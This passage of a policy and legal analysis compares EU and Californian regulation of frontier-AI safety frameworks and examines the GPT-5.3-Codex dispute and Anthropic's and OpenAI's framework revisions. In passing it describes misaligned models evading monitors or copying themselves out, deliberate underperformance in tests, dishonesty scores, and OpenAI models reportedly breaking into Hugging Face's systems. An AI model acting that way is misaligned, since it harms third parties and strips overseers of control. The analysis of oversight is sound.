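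The state laws may also be more effective together than separately. A developer will probably publish a single framework for the whole country, since each state requires it to post one on its website. If New York's office makes the developer name a test and a passing score, the developer still chooses the score, but the California Attorney General can then sue if the company skips the test, and an auditor in Illinois will look for the results.

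## The EU Code of Practice and a framework submitted to a regulator

In the European Union, a regulator can read a developer's unredacted safety framework. The law also requires developers to reduce the largest risks from their models, whatever their frameworks contain. None of the three American states now has either arrangement. But the European regulator doesn't approve a framework before it takes effect, and the developer still decides how much risk to accept.

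### The Act, the Code and the framework

Article 55 of the EU AI Act places four duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable of these models. The developer must test the model using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". It must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises developers of general-purpose models, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

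These duties generally apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws, regardless of the developer's revenue. The European Commission is reviewing the threshold, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

Article 55 states its four duties too briefly for a developer to know what would satisfy them, so Article 56 provides for codes of practice. A developer may sign a code and rely on it to show compliance with those duties. Signing is voluntary, and following the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

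Each signatory then writes its own framework. For example, a developer might promise in its framework to spend a month testing every new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The developer has a framework because of the Code, which also sets some conditions for how good the tests must be. If the tests are inadequate, the law the developer has broken is Article 55.

### Who wrote the Code and who signed it

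Codes of practice entered the AI Act late in the negotiations. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed "un-tested norms" for the models behind systems such as ChatGPT. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", a phrase close to Braithwaite's "enforced self-regulation". The final Act has binding duties as well as a code.

The AI Office appointed thirteen unpaid independent experts, rather than the companies, to write the Code, and nine of them drafted the chapter on safety and security. That chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments, divided into more specific measures. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting, and three public drafts followed. Developers had their own workshops with the experts, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and large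 online meetings.

The experts didn't need the companies' consent, and they adopted some rules that participants had opposed. But the Code was voluntary and would have been nearly useless if no major developer had signed it, which must have given the companies a good deal of bargaining power. The experts finished in July 2025, and on 1 August the Commission and a board of member state representatives published their assessments that the Code was adequate.

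Twenty-six companies signed that summer. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral among them. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any part of the code, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) reports that Meta said it worried taking part could harm AI innovation in Europe.

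Meta must still comply with Article 55 even though it refused to sign the Code. A developer that doesn't sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Commission has said that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. It will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it may count those commitments in their favour when it sets a fine.

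### What the framework contains and when the AI Office sees it

Much of the framework can be a "high-level description" of how the company assesses and reduces risk. METR had to interpret that phrase itself when it outlined a framework under the Code in November 2025. New York is arguably stricter because it requires a description "in detail".

Samwald and colleagues described some of the contents more specifically. The framework must identify when during a model's development the company will run quick tests, set criteria for accepting risk, and outline the safeguards required for each level of risk. It must also specify who is responsible for managing risk and whether governments or other outsiders have any influence over a release.

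The company must also forecast when it will have a model riskier than any it has now. If a company expects to have a model within nine months that could help with biological weapons, the AI Office can ask about safeguards while the company still has time to build them. The American state laws don't require this forecast.

Before releasing a model, the company identifies its risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. The company always assesses four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. The American definitions of catastrophic risk don't include manipulation.

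The company explains its decision in a Model Report, which has enough detail that the framework can be fairly general. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and include all the test results relevant to understanding them. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can interpret the scores themselves.

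The company must assess whether it has followed its framework and whether the framework is adequate. It must do this at least once a year, and sooner if an incident casts doubt on the framework. The Illinois audit covers only whether the company has followed its own rules, but in Europe the company makes both assessments itself.

The AI Office gets the full framework within five business days of the company "confirming" it, which means giving it the approvals that the company's own procedures require. A company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. The Office should therefore have the framework about a week before release at the latest, and often much earlier, because companies must notify the Commission once they know that a model will pass the computing threshold.

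Amendments have no waiting period of their own. A company could confirm a looser framework the day before a launch and argue that the new version applies. The AI Office might not see the change until several days after the launch, though the company would have to include a log of what it changed and why. The company may also submit its Model Report as late as release day. If the Office believes it is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead.

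### Testing at the state of the art

The Code usually requires a company's methods to be "at least state-of-the-art". Samwald and colleagues define best practice as the methods that developers of such models accept as the best available. They define the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". A signatory therefore can't defend a weak test by showing that all its competitors use the same one. California, by contrast, lets a developer settle for industry consensus.

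This standard can also become stricter without anyone amending the Code. If a university laboratory finds a better way to draw out dangerous abilities from models that passed earlier tests, signatories should start using it. But the companies partly control the standard, because they employ many of the people doing the leading research and don't have to publish all of it.

The Code also describes what good testing involves. Evaluators must work at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the criminals or spies who might misuse it. They must also guard against models that deliberately underperform and make sure others can reproduce the results. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for testing most risks with most methods.

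Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too. Samwald and colleagues define them as having no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. A developer that searches early and finds nobody qualified can proceed without them, but it must then account for the added uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

Companies can also skip outside testing for a model that is no riskier than an existing "safe reference model". Any model released before the Code's publication can be the reference, even if it never went through the Code's assessment, as long as the company knows enough about it and nothing suggests that its risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. The exception will mostly apply to smaller and cheaper models, since a company's flagship usually outperforms its predecessors.

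### How much risk is acceptable

The Code leaves this decision to the company. For each of the four listed risks, the company must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must justify how its use of these tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail. If the risk isn't acceptable by the company's own criteria, the company may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

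That is much stricter than California's requirement to describe an approach. But Samwald and colleagues did not define "acceptable" and allowed companies to estimate risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical".

Suppose two developers run the same study, and each finds that one untrained volunteer in ten can produce a workable plan for making a dangerous virus with the model's help. The first developer's limit is one in twenty, so it holds the model back and adds safeguards. The second developer's limit is one in five, so it releases the model. Both measured the risk properly and wrote a justification. The AI Office may find the second justification unconvincing, but the Code contains no figure that proves it wrong. In a dispute, experts would contradict each other, as they did in Braithwaite's cases about "true and fair" accounts.

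### Aldgate and Bexley in Europe

Bexley, the hypothetical developer whose employees question each new model for one afternoon, could hardly claim to follow the Code, because it has no outside evaluators and no safety margin, and its testing takes hours rather than weeks. Even with a perfect record of following its own framework, it would also risk a fine for breaching Article 55, which requires state-of-the-art testing whether or not a company has signed the Code.

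Aldgate, the strict developer that launched two weeks before a promised second test was due to end, might face less legal risk in Europe than in California. It would have broken its commitment under the Code to carry out its framework, but the Code is voluntary and the AI Act doesn't make breaking a framework an offence. The Commission would have to show that Aldgate's testing fell short of Article 55. Aldgate could reply that one completed test and most of another were as good as anything its competitors had done.

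In Europe, the framework is evidence of whether a company obeyed the law, while California can fine a company for breaking the framework itself. The Commission therefore can't prove a breach as easily as Braithwaite expected regulators could with self-written rules. But a developer also can't escape liability by writing weak rules and following them, which matters more for the circularity objection.

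### Publication only in summary

Signatories must publish a summary of their framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A company doesn't have to publish a framework summary if all its models count as no riskier than existing safe ones.

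The American state laws require large developers to post the framework itself, with limited redactions, whether or not doing so would reduce risk. The European public may see less than the American public, even though European officials see far more than California's do.

This makes Europe's system depend heavily on the AI Office. If its staff are too busy or too friendly with the companies, outsiders may not know enough to notice. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public interest groups to take part in regulation largely because of this danger.

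California requires the largest developers to publish a framework, which Europeans can also read. But it doesn't have to match the one they send to Brussels. A developer could publish a short framework for California, where any broken promise can lead to a fine, and send Brussels a fuller one. The Act's confidentiality rules cover information obtained under Article 55, so California's Attorney General might never find out how much the public version left out.

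### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Developers have had to comply with Article 55 since 2 August 2025, but they have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market by that date. The Commission couldn't enforce the article for the first year. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require measures that correct a breach or reduce a risk, and impose fines.

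*Art. 101* of the EU AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, roughly 300 times California's maximum for one violation. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Misleading answers to the Commission's questions are a separate ground for a fine.

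Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can't simply tell a company that its framework is too weak for Article 55 and request a better one, although it could fine the company for breaching that article. Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and having a representative in Europe, but that provision doesn't mention Article 55. Before the Commission can require a company to reduce a systemic risk, it must evaluate the model, and the evaluation must raise "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission may also restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate".

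Ordinary people have little say in enforcement. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the AI Office's public complaints tool doesn't cover the duties in Articles 53 to 55. A campaign group that thinks a model is dangerous therefore can't use the tool to complain about the developer's risk assessment. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel for such complaints, and people who work with a developer can report concerns anonymously through another tool.

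### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within the month. Mätzler dates the office's first formal requests to 24 August (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), while Mondaq gives 29 August (*The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One dealt with safety and security, including independent evaluation and monitoring models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office. Arab 48, however, reports that the Commission was reviewing answers on safety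 and security from more than 30 companies, so it isn't clear how many received the safety questions.

That review was still under way in October 2026, and Arab 48 noted that the requests did not by themselves prove a breach. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in Europe, wrote in December that supervision had been very cooperative before August. He took the requests as a sign that the Office now expected companies to have their documents ready, and to have either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

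Requests for information are the Commission's mildest power, and starting with them fits Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to begin with persuasion. A Commission official had promised a "constructive dialogue" with developers, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reported.

Asking a company how outsiders tested its model is useful only if the Office's staff can recognise a poor test. The Office has help from a panel of 60 independent scientists and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. That is more scientific support than California has planned for its enforcement staff.

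### Whether the AI Office ratifies frameworks

The EU Code of Practice doesn't have companies submit their frameworks to a regulator, at least in Braithwaite's sense. A framework takes effect when the company confirms it, and the AI Office receives it afterwards. Neither the Code nor Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Office send a framework back before it applies.

Of the older American schemes, the Code most resembles the one for oil depots' spill-prevention plans. The AI Office is better placed than the environmental agency because it receives every signatory's framework without waiting for an accident. It can also ask questions, test the model and threaten to remove it from the market, so a sensible company would probably fix a weakness the Office pointed out. But this influence depends on officials reading the framework critically, whereas under ratification a company has to wait until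 they have done so.

The Commission's position is stronger after a worrying evaluation. Samwald and colleagues count the commitments on writing and updating a framework among the measures that mitigate systemic risk, so the Commission could argue that its power to request "mitigation measures" includes requesting a better framework. If the company offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding. The company then writes rules, a public authority approves them, and the company can presumably be penalized for breaking them. This is very close to what Braithwaite proposed, but it is available only for an AI model that already worries the Commission. The American settlements over deceptive privacy policies had the same limitation.

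The Commission must assess whether non-signatories such as Meta have adequate alternative measures, which is a more direct judgement than it has to make about a signatory's framework. But the AI Act doesn't require a non-signatory to wait for a favourable assessment before it releases a model.

The Code itself went through something like ratification when the Commission and the member states' board judged it adequate. But they approved common instructions for writing frameworks, not any company's framework. Ayres and Braithwaite would probably have called this a form of coregulation, except that independent experts wrote the common rules instead of an industry association.

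### Whether Article 55 is a public floor

Article 55 sets a legal minimum that no company can lower by rewriting its framework. Georgetown University's CSET, a policy research centre, describes the Code's safety chapter as a "minimum standard of practice". That seems right for testing, because a developer that runs no adversarial tests, or relies on methods that researchers abandoned long ago, breaks the law whatever its framework says.

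The minimum for safety is much vaguer. Article 55 requires developers to "mitigate" systemic risks but sets no level to which they must reduce them. Read literally, the duty could cover every risk, however small, or it could be satisfied by any safeguard. Samwald and colleagues interpreted it as a duty to keep risk acceptable and left each company to decide what level of risk is acceptable. Article 55 contains nothing as definite as the injury rates that Braithwaite suggested for coal mines.

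The duty is vague, but courts apply vague standards all the time, and a developer that set its limit at one attack a year would surely lose. Less extreme cases are harder because the Commission has to prove that the company's choice was negligent. Article 55 can therefore stop a reckless developer but would be difficult to use against one that is merely more tolerant of risk than the public would like.

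The Commission can define the minimum more precisely. It could ask Europe's standards bodies for a "harmonised standard", and companies that met it would be legally presumed to comply. It had not requested one when the Code came into use. Under *Recital 117* of the EU AI Act, it could also have imposed common rules if the experts had failed to finish an adequate code. Experts will probably revise the Code every couple of years, and a later version could set numerical limits for at least some risks. Signatories might then withdraw, but they would still have to satisfy Article 55 in some other way.

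### The EU rules against the checklist

The EU has more of Braithwaite's model than any of the three states, especially in its internal controls. A signatory can satisfy the Code's rules on responsibility by giving a board committee oversight of risk, appointing a senior executive who monitors risk and doesn't also run research or products, and having an internal audit function report to the board. Braithwaite proposed much the same reporting lines. But the Code lets companies choose another structure, and nobody has to tell the AI Office when management overrules the safety staff.

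| Element | In the EU? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to write rules | Yes for signatories | Others must show adequate alternative means of compliance |
| Public floor | In part | Article 55 requires state-of-the-art testing and some mitigation, but sets no level of acceptable risk |
| Ratification | No | The AI Office receives frameworks after companies have confirmed them |
| Outside comment | On the Code only | Nobody outside the company needs to comment on its framework |
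| Internal compliance group | Largely | The Code favours a risk executive and auditors separate from product managers, but allows other structures |
| Duty to report overruling | No | The Model Report explains the decision to release, but need not mention internal objections |
| Public audit | Yes, as a power | The Commission can demand records and evaluate the model itself |
| Punishment | Yes, for breaching the Act | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million; breaking a framework is not an offence in itself |
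| Defaults and escalation | In part | Powers rise from questions to recall, but no stricter rulebook replaces a weak framework |

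## The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute over what an ambiguous framework requires

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking it. The group alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, on 5 February 2026 without safeguards that the company's own framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that this could become the first test of the law. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied because the safeguards didn't apply to this model, but it admitted that the relevant wording was ambiguous.

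### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of serious software flaws. Fortune (2026) reported on the day of GPT-5.3-Codex's release that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called it the company's first model to reach that level.

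OpenAI was more careful in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High. But the model had passed the warning thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, so the company couldn't rule out High and treated the model as if it had reached that level.

At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to tighten its security and guard against misuse by outside users. If OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company, it must also guard against misalignment, a model acting against its developers' intentions. A misaligned model that is good at hacking might switch off the software that monitors it, or copy itself to computers outside the company.

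OpenAI came close to conceding that it didn't have these last safeguards. It had been monitoring its models' internal coding work for five months, but the monitoring ran separately from the work and couldn't stop a harmful action. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which its staff must show that they have dealt with a risk. The two sides therefore disagreed much more about what OpenAI's framework required than about what OpenAI had done.

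### Testing the two readings

| Passage | Wording |
|---|---|
| Framework: safeguards at High cyber capability | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment |
| Framework: the risk at that level | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine its handling of all other risks |
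| Framework: appendix on misalignment | A "lack of autonomous capability" is one of the claims that can satisfy the standard |
| System card | OpenAI meant the safeguards to apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |

The Midas Project relied on the first passage, whose only condition is large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI limited the neighbouring item in its list of safeguards to external deployment, so it evidently could have added autonomy as a condition in the same way.

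The appendix supports the group's reading even more strongly. Under it, OpenAI can meet the standard against misalignment by establishing one or more of several claims, and the first is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. If the standard applied only to autonomous models, OpenAI could never establish that claim for a model subject to it, and would have had little reason to list it. OpenAI could answer that the appendix is only illustrative. But High cyber capability is the only High level for which the framework lists misalignment safeguards, so it is hard to see where else the claim would be useful.

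OpenAI's reading has some support too. The framework describes two dangers from a model at this level: criminals could carry out more attacks, and an autonomous model could get past OpenAI's own controls. The misuse safeguards seem to address the first danger and the misalignment safeguards the second. Under the framework, staff are also supposed to choose safeguards based on how a particular deployment could plausibly lead to harm. If only an autonomous model could cause the second harm, a model without autonomy wouldn't need the misalignment safeguards.

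OpenAI did not invent the doubt to excuse itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review from April 2025, had already concluded that High cyber capability "probably" triggered the misalignment safeguards, but that they might apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy. The reviewer wanted the safeguards to apply more widely and so had no motive to find a loophole. Others saw no ambiguity, including Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who said so publicly in February. The writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account from the Midas Project's side.

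The Midas Project's reading is probably better, because OpenAI's makes part of the appendix pointless. Under the Midas Project's reading, the sentence about autonomy still serves to explain why the safeguards matter.

Both readings let OpenAI use a model that truly lacks long-range autonomy, so the practical difference between them is smaller than it looks. They differ on what OpenAI must do when it doesn't know whether a model has that autonomy. Under the group's reading, OpenAI has to show that the model lacks it or else protect itself in some other way, while under OpenAI's reading it seems to be enough that nobody has shown that the model has it.

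### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluations of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests work done through typed computer commands. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model hadn't demonstrated long-range autonomy on the substitute tests, and that the company's internal experts agreed. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

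The results in the system card are mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, and OpenAI thought this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on hard hacking problems after tens of hours. But when Irregular, an outside security laboratory, tested it on scenarios that required planning an attack in several stages, it solved none.

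OpenAI's framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack. This is very close to automating a whole attack, which is one of the two ways a model can reach High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had said it couldn't rule out either of them, so it is hard to see how it could be confident that the model lacked autonomy. Autonomy and attack automation aren't identical, since an autonomous attacker may also need to deceive people, and OpenAI's simulated networks had weaker defences than a hardened target. Still, OpenAI treated the model as dangerous at hacking because it couldn't rule that out, but as lacking autonomy because its tests hadn't demonstrated any. The framework doesn't specify which approach to take when autonomy is uncertain.

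### How a court might read a self-written rule

A court could defer to the developer's interpretation of its own framework, as American courts sometimes defer to government agencies that interpret their own regulations. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), however, the Supreme Court limited this deference to rules that remain genuinely ambiguous after a judge has tried every ordinary means of interpreting them. It also excluded interpretations that an agency adopts merely because they are convenient in a lawsuit. A company with a product to sell has a weaker claim to deference than a public agency.

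OpenAI could point out that its framework reserves many decisions to the company. An internal Safety Advisory Group settles doubts about whether the framework covers a model, and the company's leadership makes final release decisions and may accept any remaining risk. Courts generally defer to the administrators of employee benefit plans when the plan gives them discretion to interpret it. But if judges treated safety frameworks the same way, every developer could reserve the right to decide what its promises mean, and the Attorney General could rarely prove a breach.

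The opposite approach is to read ambiguity against the author, as California law does with contracts when nothing else resolves the uncertainty. The rationale is that whoever wrote the text could have made it clear, which applies well to a framework that OpenAI wrote alone. OpenAI might object that the state shouldn't fine anyone for breaking an unclear rule. That objection, though strong when the government wrote the rule, is weak when the defendant wrote it.

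But interpreting ambiguity against developers would help only where a promise has two possible meanings. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" isn't ambiguous in that sense, because it openly leaves the choice of safeguards to the company.

A court could also ask what the public would understand. The Federal Trade Commission does this with advertising: if reasonable consumers could take a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. This approach suits SB 53 best, because the legislature wanted outsiders to be able to rely on published frameworks, and outsiders can't know what a company privately meant. It would probably count against OpenAI, since several informed readers took the stricter meaning and even the doubtful reviewer thought it more likely. But the commission's rule covers deceptive statements, and a judge might not extend it to SB 53's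 separate duty to comply with a framework.

When a mine's plan is ambiguous, regulators can use the provision's history, its purpose, or inspectors' consistent enforcement of it to show what the operator and the agency both intended. OpenAI never had to agree on its framework's wording with a regulator, so a court has no such history to consult, and the only direct evidence of what OpenAI intended comes from OpenAI.

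### Which document the law enforces

The Attorney General might first have to prove that SB 53 covers the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, states that it is the company's framework under the California law. It is also the public summary of the framework that OpenAI keeps for the EU Code. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach to the most serious risks, one that sometimes goes beyond what the law requires.

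It isn't clear whether the governance framework already applied in February 2026. If it did, OpenAI could have broken the Preparedness Framework without breaching its duty under SB 53 to follow the governance framework. But in the reply Nolan reported, OpenAI defended its interpretation of the Preparedness Framework and didn't claim that the document had no legal force.

The governance framework would be much harder to violate. It divides hacking ability into three tiers, the second of which closely matches High in the Preparedness Framework. But it gives descriptions and examples for its tiers, while the Preparedness Framework lists required safeguards. OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures to reduce risk to acceptable levels, and calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. A prosecutor would have trouble finding anything in it as specific as the Preparedness Framework's item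 about misalignment safeguards.

SB 53 also bans misleading statements, in any document, about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could apply that ban to statements in the Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI could invoke the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

### Whether a note on release day can cure a breach

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, explained what it had meant, and promised to make this more explicit in future versions of the framework. If OpenAI's reading was correct all along, there was no breach, but if it was wrong, the note changed the framework by narrowing an existing duty. The published framework still contained the old wording, and a paragraph in one model's system card doesn't obviously meet SB 53's requirement to publish the changed framework.

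The timing is also awkward for OpenAI. The disputed safeguards address the dangers of using a model inside the company, and developers normally use their models internally before selling them. A note published on release day came too late to change what the framework required during any large-scale internal use in January. OpenAI might argue that it had adopted the narrower meaning earlier and was still within the 30-day deadline for publishing changes, but that would be hard to reconcile with having only recently noticed the problem.

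The note helps OpenAI against an accusation of dishonesty, but it also strengthens the case that OpenAI didn't follow its framework. Gallagher contrasts the system card's introduction, where OpenAI wrote that it was activating the safeguards associated with High capability, with OpenAI's later admission about monitoring. Someone who read only the introduction could have been misled, but a court would probably consider the whole document.

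The law should encourage companies to clarify unclear promises, and a clarification can reasonably apply to what they do afterwards. If it also excused what they had already done, developers could skip a safeguard they found inconvenient and then claim that the promise had been ambiguous.

### Complaints and enforcement by December 2026

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of December 2026, no SB 53 penalty for GPT-5.3-Codex or any other model seems to have become public. Investigations can easily take more than ten months, so the absence of a public penalty isn't strong evidence that the state rejected the allegation. The Midas Project, as a private group, couldn't take the case to court itself.

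The question came up again in July, after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the break-in and served a subpoena in September. On 16 November he sued OpenAI.

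The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits from risky practices. Neither account mentions SB 53, so it is unclear whether the complaint also relies on that law. Either way, Bonta had a good reason to use broader laws, because a court order or the loss of profits could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's fines.

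The Midas Project has made similar allegations against other developers. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February it released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model still applied, then that Google had carried out additional ones. This allegation is harder to assess than the one against OpenAI, because it depends on which model and which tests Google used, and Google published no equivalent of OpenAI's admission about monitoring.

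The allegation against Elon Musk's xAI involved a much clearer rule. In August 2025 the company published a framework that barred it from releasing any model with a dishonesty rate above 50 per cent on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9 per cent. xAI responded that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so the state couldn't have fined the company under it.

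### Whether the framework made a breach easier to prove

The OpenAI case partly supports Braithwaite's prediction that precise self-written rules would spare prosecutors an argument between experts. Without a framework, the Attorney General would have had to prove that using GPT-5.3-Codex inside the company was unreasonably dangerous. Instead, the main legal question was whether one of the framework's requirements depended on autonomy. OpenAI's own system card also supplied much of the evidence, roughly as Braithwaite hoped compliance directors' reports would.

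But if OpenAI's reading is correct, someone has to decide whether the model had an ability that nobody can measure well, and experts will again disagree. The rule was specific enough for OpenAI to be accused of breaking it, but too vague to settle whether it had. xAI's numerical limit worked better because anyone could compare the model's score with it, though xAI still claimed an exception for coding models.

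Braithwaite's prediction also assumed that an agency would have examined the rule before it took effect. The reviewer found the ambiguity in OpenAI's framework ten months before the dispute by reading the published text, but could only mention it in a footnote. An official with the same doubt and the power to ratify the framework could have withheld approval until OpenAI chose one meaning. OpenAI later chose the meaning that required less of it.

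Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of developers. Like the hypothetical Aldgate, OpenAI could have changed its framework first. If it had added the autonomy condition before it began using GPT-5.3-Codex widely, the Midas Project would have had no breach to allege.

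## Anthropic and OpenAI rewrite their frameworks

If the state can fine a company for breaking a promise, the company has a reason to promise less. Privacy policies grew longer and harder to read while regulators were enforcing them, and AI developers could respond to enforcement similarly. In February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its best-known promise, to pause development if it couldn't keep the risks of its models acceptably low. In August OpenAI announced it would revise its framework too.

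The timing is weaker evidence than it seems that the law caused these changes. Each company now has two frameworks, one for regulators and one of its own. Anthropic's promise to pause was in its own framework, which California doesn't directly enforce.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control. It sorts models into tiers by capability and describes how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents.

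In its announcement, Anthropic named this document as its framework for SB 53 and other regulations. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, would remain a voluntary statement of what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law.

The fine for breaking a framework therefore probably doesn't apply to a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy. The Attorney General could argue that it does, because SB 53 defines a framework by its content, not its title, and the Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of written protocols for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic seems to have anticipated this argument. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats as an example, and deals with SB 53's definition in "separate compliance frameworks".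 A court would probably start with the document that the company published as its legal framework, though the ban on misleading statements covers both documents.

Anthropic also wrote in December that the law ensured that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". That is true of the compliance framework, since SB 53 requires a company to publish and justify a material change within 30 days. For the voluntary policy, the public has to rely on Anthropic's own stricter promise to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect.

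### What version 3.0 changed

The old policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. When a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have the next level of safeguards in place, or else stop training or hold the model back. Anthropic activated the third level in May 2025, mainly to prevent people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. This level includes filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model weights.

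Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the old requirements for future models moved into the second group. Williams and Freund compared the versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI.

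| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that Anthropic can't make acceptable | Pause training or deployment | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Safeguards for more capable models | Required levels, the higher ones mostly undefined | Recommendations for the industry, based on a "strong argument" for safety |
| Security against theft by governments | Part of a future required level | A recommendation for the industry |
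| Automated AI research | A written case for safety once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold, with no promise of such a case |
| Existing safeguards against weapons | Required | Still required |
| Public reporting | Mainly reports on individual models | Reports on overall risk every three to six months, including some models in internal use |

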